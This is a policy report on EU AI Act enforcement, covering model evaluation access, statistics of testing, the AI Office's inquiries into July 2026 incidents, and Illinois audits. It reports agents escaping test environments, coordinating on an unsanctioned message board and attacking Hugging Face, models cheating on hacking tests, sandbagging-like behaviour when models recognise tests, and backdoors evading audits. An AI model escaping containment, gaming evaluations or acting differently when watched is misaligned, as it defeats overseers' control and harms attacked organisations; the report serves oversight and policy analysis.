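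That record may stay private. The office must give reasons when it turns down a request for information, but the regulation contains no such duty when it closes an alert, and does not expressly require it to tell the AI Board about the closure. The Future of Life Institute proposed publishing alerts with the names of the model and provider removed, along with a summary of the office's decision on each. The final regulation requires neither. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since an alert rests on suspicion and could harm a provider that has done nothing wrong. But the institute's proposal would have dealt with much of that problem, and without it a hesitant office risks little public criticism for closing an alert.

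Money and time also limit the panel. Most members have full-time jobs elsewhere. The Commission pays them only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative do so unpaid. Alerts that the office would rather not receive are therefore the hardest to produce. The panel can ask the office to obtain information, but Virkkunen told journalists in November that the Commission lacked a full picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press.

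The panel's members can also prepare opinions and recommendations on their own initiative, and the secretariat must publish these unless they would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The secretariat must also publish the conclusions of hearings. If the office closed an alert without explanation, the panel could set out its general concerns in an opinion, but its members could not disclose confidential evidence.

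## What access can an official evaluation get, and what can it show?

By May 2026, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, but still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested the model. The Commission could not compel providers to cooperate then, but in an official evaluation it can now ask for almost anything that the provider's own staff can use. It is less certain what the results would prove, because even a long test covers a tiny share of what people will ask a model to do.

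### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 in the European Commission's text mentions only APIs and other "appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 is more specific. The Commission may ask for:

- an API, through which evaluators can send the model thousands of prompts automatically
- internal access
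- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model

It may also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its employees, and the list is not exhaustive. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. Doubts about a provider's copyright policy would hardly justify access to the model's weights, but a suspicion that the model could help someone build a biological weapon might.

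The Commission requests access through a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and sets a deadline. The decision can also require a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. An evaluator who can send only a few prompts a minute may never collect enough answers for a reliable statistic. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

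Article 2 does not mention training data, or versions of the model without safety training, which evaluators often want. If the provider's own testers use such a version, the clause on employee access should cover it. The Commission can request documents about the training data under Article 91, but it is less clear whether an evaluator could search the data itself.

The Commission can also have the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts could train its model to pass those tests without fixing the underlying fault. The draft would have let the Commission have logging measures removed as well as disabled, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final version mentions only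 disabling them.

The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation, and outside evaluators are often short of time. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model, narrowed its plans and then received only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators with so little time can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat failed runs. The Commission could avoid this by writing a longer period into the conditions of access.

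The AI Office is still gathering views on how deep access should work. It plans an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations. In these evaluations, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the office asks whether this access should include training data, logs of internal use and models that the provider uses only internally. It also asks how long the access should last and when a provider could delay publication of the results.

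### Who carries out the evaluation

Article 4 of the European Commission's regulation gives the Commission several ways to find independent experts if the AI Office does not run the test itself. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, and may use the call to build a standing list of experts it can appoint without a further selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules, which probably suit a specialist testing company better than an individual academic. The standing list and the panel would be the quickest routes in an urgent case.

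Appointed experts must meet the same basic criteria as panel members, including independence from providers. The Commission must also assess whether they have adequate information security, or can use another party's. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

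Under the regulation, each call sets out the more specific skills required. The AI Office has consulted specialists at a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators under the Code of Practice, but the European Commission's invitation excluded the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint.

### What deeper access reveals

Someone testing a released chatbot has to work through its filters and usage limits. If the chatbot declines to write an attack on software, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safety training blocked the answer. Before release, a provider can supply a version without that training and switch off the filters, so the tester can measure the ability itself. The provider can also show the tester the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering.

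This is still black-box access, because the evaluators only send inputs and read the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found that the publicly known outside audits of leading private models had relied mainly on this kind of access. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a hidden trigger, such as a certain phrase. They also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that outside access was still often limited to prompting and depended on the developer's discretion.

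With grey-box access, evaluators see part of what happens inside the model. A language model gives every possible next token a probability before one is chosen. Evaluators who can read those probabilities can see how likely the model was to give a dangerous answer that it did not give during the test. They may also be able to fine-tune the model on their own examples. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and a few new examples can bring it back. Fine-tuning therefore gives a better estimate of the most the model can do, which matters if customers can also fine-tune it or somebody steals the weights.

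White-box access adds the model's gradients, which show how a small change to an input or to the model's internal numbers would affect the output. Evaluators can use gradients to search systematically for prompts that make the model fail, including some that look like gibberish and that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. Evaluators can also alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, which can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts did not trigger.

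Activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a model that might tell conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which this did not happen. If a classifier could not predict the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to them. These methods are still imperfect, and a classifier can also fail because researchers trained it badly.

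Source code, documents and training data can help evaluators find faults they might otherwise miss, for example by revealing shortcuts taken in training or internal tests that went badly. Evaluators may also need the model's scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step, because scaffolding can greatly change performance even when the model stays the same. With access to the hosting infrastructure, they could check whether customers receive the version the provider documented and whether the provider protects the weights as Article 55 requires.

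The power to change the system's state could help evaluators assess models that behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran an experiment with OpenAI and describes it in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Standard black-box access does not allow this editing.

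Reading a model's chain of thought is also not enough to detect whether it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview stated that it recognized a test 0.8% of the time, while methods that read its activations found unstated recognition 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research has an interest in wider access because it is an outside evaluator, but Anthropic's result comes from a developer's tests of its own model.

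Evaluators also have reasons to start with prompts. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), black-box tests work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves in practice, and carry less risk of leaks. The paper treats prompting as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Charnock and colleagues suggest deciding by the stakes, so that black-box access might suit a minor update, grey-box access a significant jump in ability, and white-box access a release that depends on the test results. An official evaluation of a suspected systemic risk would usually need more than prompts.

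### Security and trade secrets

Providers have good reasons to worry about deep access. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. More limited access can also leak secrets, since researchers have worked out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returned. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack, and that someone who tests models for several companies may unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

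Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. The industry has since become more open to outside testing. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, supports such testing "where appropriate", if it is secure and fits its purpose.

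Providers can reduce most of these risks without refusing access. They can keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators run white-box analyses through a special API. Evaluators can also develop tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. The API needs careful design because some combinations of internal numbers would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights. If an API is too restrictive, evaluators can work at the provider's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of who opened which file also help protect the provider. Casper and colleagues point out that a company's own researchers may be a bigger threat to its know-how than auditors, since competitors regularly recruit them.

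Other methods are meant to let evaluators test a model without seeing any of its secrets, but Charnock and colleagues think these methods need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, began working on such methods with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

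One of these safeguards is a record of what evaluators opened, which helps a provider trace a leak. However, the Commission can have the provider stop keeping this record. The Commission could keep its own instead and let a neutral party check it after a suspected leak, but the regulation does not require this.

Evaluators also have to contain the models they test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. AI agents with access to the open internet had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. Before resuming, it tightened limits on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, as AISI's *Building a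 more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

The AI Office would face the same danger. In May, a spokesman gave no specifics when journalists asked how the Commission would secure its access to a model, The Decoder reported. The regulation adopted in July requires appointed experts to maintain security protocols but contains no equivalent technical rules for the office's own staff.

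### What recent public evaluations found

The British and American institutes have more experience testing models than the AI Office. According to Edwards, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards.

On 23 July 2026, the two institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The other part simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide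 margin* gives the results, which also cover GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 0.3% to 45%, so the test shows that the model can complete the attack but gives only a vague idea of how often. The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the figures for those models do not show what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks.

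AISI also tracks how models' hacking ability changes over time. It assigns each task a length, based on how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

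How the two models rank can also depend on the test. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The 95% intervals (about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5) overlap too much to say which model is better. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, 71.4% against 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

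### From a score to a finding of risk

The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to order a provider to reduce a systemic risk. Before it can treat a test score as grounds for that concern, it has to know how the test could have gone wrong and whether the error would make the score too high or too low.

Many tests understate what a model can do. AISI capped each task in its time series at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. In its simulated attacks it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that. An attacker with more money or better scaffolding could get better performance from the same model.

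Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. All five leading models in another AISI study broke the rules of hacking tests in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that reaches the answer by a forbidden route can get credit for a skill it lacks. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, as AISI acknowledges, so success there may not carry over to a well-guarded company.

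A model's ability to recognise tests is harder to correct for, because evaluators do not know how much it changes the model's behaviour. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

Contamination can also inflate scores. If a benchmark's questions and answers end up in the training data, a model can do well from memory. Government testers therefore want questions that no developer has seen. The American company Scale AI built one such set with CAISI, which has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The set contains 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI tested about 30 models on it, and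 the best got roughly 67% right.

Keeping the questions private still leaves some doubt about a score. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Even if the 600 chemistry questions are a fair random sample of that population, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the questions are unusually easy or hard, the error could be much larger.

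Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation gives a success rate at which hacking ability becomes an unacceptable risk, so even a perfectly accurate score would not settle how much ability is too much. The joint test showed that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. How much harm would follow depends on who uses the model, what tools they already have and how well their targets defend themselves.

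For chemical and biological risks, evaluators try to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model's help than without it. Agreed methods for this are still in development. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked for public comments on a draft in November 2026.

Results also go out of date. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the version AISI had tested before release, and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Longer evaluations can make this worse, since a provider may change the model substantially before they finish. The Commission could name the exact version in its access decision and repeat the main tests after a major update.

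### How many clean tests are enough?

A very rare failure can matter a great deal in a model that answers millions of requests a day. Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

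Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If evaluators run 300 trials and see no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 1%. If the rate were higher, they would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 trials without a failure.

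If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 300 trials will find no failures 97% of the time, yet the model will fail about 100 times a day if it handles a million requests a day. If evaluators see one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so they need roughly 47,000 trials to support a claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

Running 30,000 trials is feasible for short questions but may not be for long tasks. With AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt at the simulated network attack, 30,000 attempts would use up to 3 trillion tokens.

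The trials also have to be independent, and often they are not. Evaluators might write 300 scenarios and produce 100 variants of each. If a model handles one variant well, it will probably handle the others well too. With m variants per scenario and a correlation of ρ between their results, a standard approximation for the effective number of trials is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 30,000 trials include 100 variants of each scenario, and results for variants of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 2,750 independent trials. The bound is then roughly 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

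The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. A criminal will keep looking for a prompt that works, and a model that can detect tests may behave differently in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

Grey-box access can save some of this work. Suppose a harmful answer consists of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who can read the token probabilities can calculate this directly, while one who can only sample answers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. But the calculation covers only one specific answer, and a harmful plan can take too many forms to check them all this way.

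### The case for relying on tests

These limits weaken a clean result more than a bad one, so an official evaluation is better suited to justifying action against a model than to clearing it. Thousands of clean trials can miss a rare failure, but one dangerous result can establish that a model has an ability, provided the evaluators have checked that it did not cheat. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in only one of ten attempts, which was enough to establish that it could. If a hurried test finds a serious problem, a more thorough test will often find a bigger one.

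Comparisons between models can also be useful when the absolute scores are doubtful, because the lack of defenders in a simulated network helps every model in the same test. CAISI has used such comparisons to estimate that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These results could help the Commission decide which models are close enough to the most advanced ones to belong in the systemic-risk class.

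Some evaluators think tests have already answered important questions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, called test results among the best evidence the industry has on safety, but conceded that it is hard to say at any given time whether they are sufficient. Without its own tests, the AI Office would have to rely mainly on what providers disclose and on what goes wrong after release.

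## What has the AI Office done with its powers so far?

So far the AI Office has only requested information. On 4 December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported this statement and, citing unnamed sources, a Commission plan to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

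### The July incidents

In mid-July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models left the closed environment where the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human had directed them to, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

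On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said the next day that both companies had told the Commission privately before going public. One official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally", The Indian Express reported, and the Commission gained the power to do so on 2 August.

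More cases came to light over the following weeks. MLex (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website. In a speech to the scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen cited further losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The problem therefore extends well beyond the two companies the Commission has questioned most closely, and panel members worried that many more incidents were going unreported.

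### The first requests for information

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests on 26 August. The later date probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the Commission's action, published over the weekend of 29 August.

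The office sent requests about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and requests about copyright and training data to about 20 companies, according to Virkkunen's figures in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv and Mondaq both put the number of companies that received the copyright requests alone at more than 30. But on 1 September the Commission gave "more than thirty" as the number for both subjects together, which fits Virkkunen's figures better, so the total is probably about 30.

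In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the safety requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The office asked how providers prevent a person or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Other questions covered how much access outside testers get and what providers do with their safety recommendations. The office sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation along with the questions. Virkkunen said that good evaluation needs enough time as well as expertise.

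The Commission did not name the recipients in August. Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Some providers got no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months, so a company's absence from the list is weak evidence of whether it complies.

The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had ignored informal questions about copyright. These may be the easiest cases to win, and the first fine could well be for failing to publish a summary. Anyone can check whether a provider has published one, while a case about poor risk assessment would require the Commission to judge technical decisions made inside a lab.

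According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Despite the name, providers have to answer, because Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests. Euractiv reported that the Commission could send a second request to a company that did not answer, and that the company would risk a fine only after that. The office seems to be giving providers a warning that the Act does not require.

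### Questions about the incidents themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the July incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and turned to formal requests, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) sets out these findings in detail. The August questions were fairly general, but on 6 November the office sent the two companies further questions about the incidents themselves.

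Bloomberg's sources say the office sent the incident questions in October. Virkkunen's date of November is more reliable because she gave it on the record, only days after the office sent them. The October contact may have been less formal.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had reported their incidents as the Act requires. But Virkkunen added, according to ECO, that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. This is a weakness of any system that relies on incident reports, because providers can report only what they have noticed.

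| Power | Use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | Two sets on 24 August; more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
| Official evaluation | None announced |
| Requested measures or binding commitments | None announced |
| Formal proceedings | None opened; planned for December or January, according to Bloomberg |
| Fines | None |

No official evaluation has followed, for practical reasons. The regulation on evaluations and proceedings entered into force only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. In July, Virkkunen had said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that a planned expansion of the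 EU's evaluation capacity should be operational by 2027.

An evaluation would also be of limited use in these two cases. It could show what a model can do, but the Commission mostly needs to know how the companies ran their tests in July, what they knew about the risks and when they noticed the escape. For that it needs internal records and answers from the companies.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

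The Commission will have to deal with two exemptions before it can fine either company over the July incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in research, development or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development activity before a provider puts a model on the market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that treating an escape as putting an agent into service is a stretch.

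The Commission has given more than one answer. In September it told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing of this kind, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources describe a third approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. These arguments do not all cover the same models, so it matters a great deal which models escaped.

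#### If the model was already on the market

Suppose a provider runs a hacking test on a model that is already available in the EU, and the model escapes. Article 2(8) would not exempt the provider, because it covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. Article 55 would apply in full, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the model secure. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to assess and reduce these risks "along the entire model lifecycle".

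The Commission's guidelines treat everything from one large pre-training run as a single model, so the Act would probably also cover an unreleased update to a released model. Scannell's statement is too broad for models like these.

The Commission would still have to prove a breach. An escape shows that the provider failed to contain the model. It does not by itself show that the provider assessed the risk badly or acted negligently, which the Commission must establish before imposing a fine.

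#### If nobody outside the company had used it

The companies' position is much stronger if the model came from a new pre-training run and only their own testers had used it. In EU product law, placing something on the market involves supplying it to somebody, and a company whose agent breaks into Hugging Face has not supplied the model to Hugging Face.

An agent is also an AI system, and a provider can bring a system under the Act by putting it into service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the definition of putting into service, which covers supplying a system for first use, or the provider's own use of it in the Union, "for its intended purpose". An attack on another company was presumably not the agent's intended purpose, so the definition may not cover that use.

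The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. An agent's accidental escape onto the internet is not such a test, although it happens in the real world. In the Act, the term refers to planned trials, which *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes as temporary tests outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval, to gather data and check that a system conforms to the rules.

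According to Euronews, the Commission compares an escaped model to a virus leaking from a lab. The comparison is a good argument for giving a regulator power over such escapes, but it does not show that the Act already grants that power.

The Commission has a better case if the company was also using the model for its own work. Companies often do this before a release, and Pistillo, of Apollo Research, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Pistillo argues that the Act covers internal use unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research and development, but calls the question open. The Commission's guidelines are more cautious, and include internal use if it is essential to a service for others in the EU or affects people's rights there. A model that has only been tested would not obviously meet either condition.

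If the company later releases the model, the Commission could also argue that it may then examine how the company handled the model's risks during the July tests. Under the Code, providers must assess systemic risks during development too, and continue developing a model only if they find the risks acceptable. Virkkunen has likewise said that advanced models must undergo evaluation before they reach the EU market. These duties would mean little if the office could never look at what a provider did before release.

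The provider would reply that Article 2(8) excludes the testing itself from the Act, and that a voluntary code cannot undo that exclusion. The Commission could answer that it was only checking whether the provider had properly assessed the risks of a product it now sells, not regulating the test. That seems the most promising way to bring a case about an unreleased model, and it is close to what Bloomberg's sources describe. It would not work for a model that the provider never released.

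#### What is still unknown

MLex describes the OpenAI models as unreleased. Less is public about Anthropic's, and reports differ on whether one model was involved or three. In September the Commission declined to discuss specific versions or their availability in the EU. In November it asked which models were behind the incidents, and the answers should give it the facts it needs to choose between these arguments.

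Providers' duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, and the escapes happened in July. A company could also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weaknesses in containment or monitoring continued after 2 August.

In April 2026, before the incidents, the European Commission described its regulatory thinking about AI agents as "only preliminary". By 30 July, when it announced the start of enforcement, it was presenting the Act's rules for the most advanced models as a way to address AI acting outside human control.

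Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each incident separately "is not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption does cover escaped models, he thinks the EU would have to update the Act, because the danger begins when the technology exists rather than when a company launches it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

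Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the dispute. A fine would probably bring the question before the court, because the company could challenge it. If the Commission instead accepted promises of better containment, the law would remain unclear.

### How hard should the office push?

Days before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use these powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the whole regime would lack credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, but not to neglect biological risks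 or loss of control just because nobody had yet seen a "warning shot".

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies in Europe, was also impatient, complaining that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with silence.

The Commission prefers to start by talking with providers. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office had been receiving information from providers and holding technical talks with them since 2025, and planned to intensify those talks after August. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were carrying it out. Companies may also tell the regulator less if they expect a fine for every admission.

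The July incidents give each side some support. OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission before telling the public, which suggests that the relationship had some value. But the documents they offered were not enough, and the Commission learned of some incidents from the press. A year after the duty to provide training-data summaries began to apply, talks had also failed to get them from many companies, so on that issue at least, the office had little to gain from waiting longer.

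The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, shows how slow the next stages can be. The Commission has supervised the biggest platforms under it since April 2023. By December 2026 it had opened more than a dozen proceedings and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It had fined three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million).

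Critics call this record hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants to improve services, not impose fines for their own sake. It recently closed one line of investigation into Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised among other things to make it easier to report illegal content.

Other investigations of the two platforms continue. In December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, in proceedings opened in April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Meta can still respond before the Commission decides on a fine. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and also took 32 months to reach preliminary findings, it would issue them in September 2029.

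A case about a few incidents in one summer could well be quicker than one about advertising across two huge platforms, but it could also be slower, because the Commission has never brought a case under this part of the AI Act and would have to argue about the research exemption from the start. Either way, the company would probably have replaced the models long before the case ended. A fine could still influence how it and other developers test later models.

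Touzet's three-to-six-month period ends in early February 2027. If the Commission opens the two cases when Bloomberg's sources expect, it will do so within that period, but a decision could still be years away.

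## What do compulsory outside audits check, and can they be trusted?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which no other US state does. The auditor, chosen by the company, will check whether the company has followed the law and kept its own safety promises. The requirement comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

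### The Illinois audit

Only a "large frontier developer" needs an audit. This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. For a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it would begin on 1 April 2029. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

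The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

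The audit does not cover other parts of the Act, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents and the protection of whistleblowers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and the law firm Cooley describe an audit of the whole Act, but the Act's text supports the narrower audit described in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). An auditor could still look at incidents indirectly, because the framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to them.

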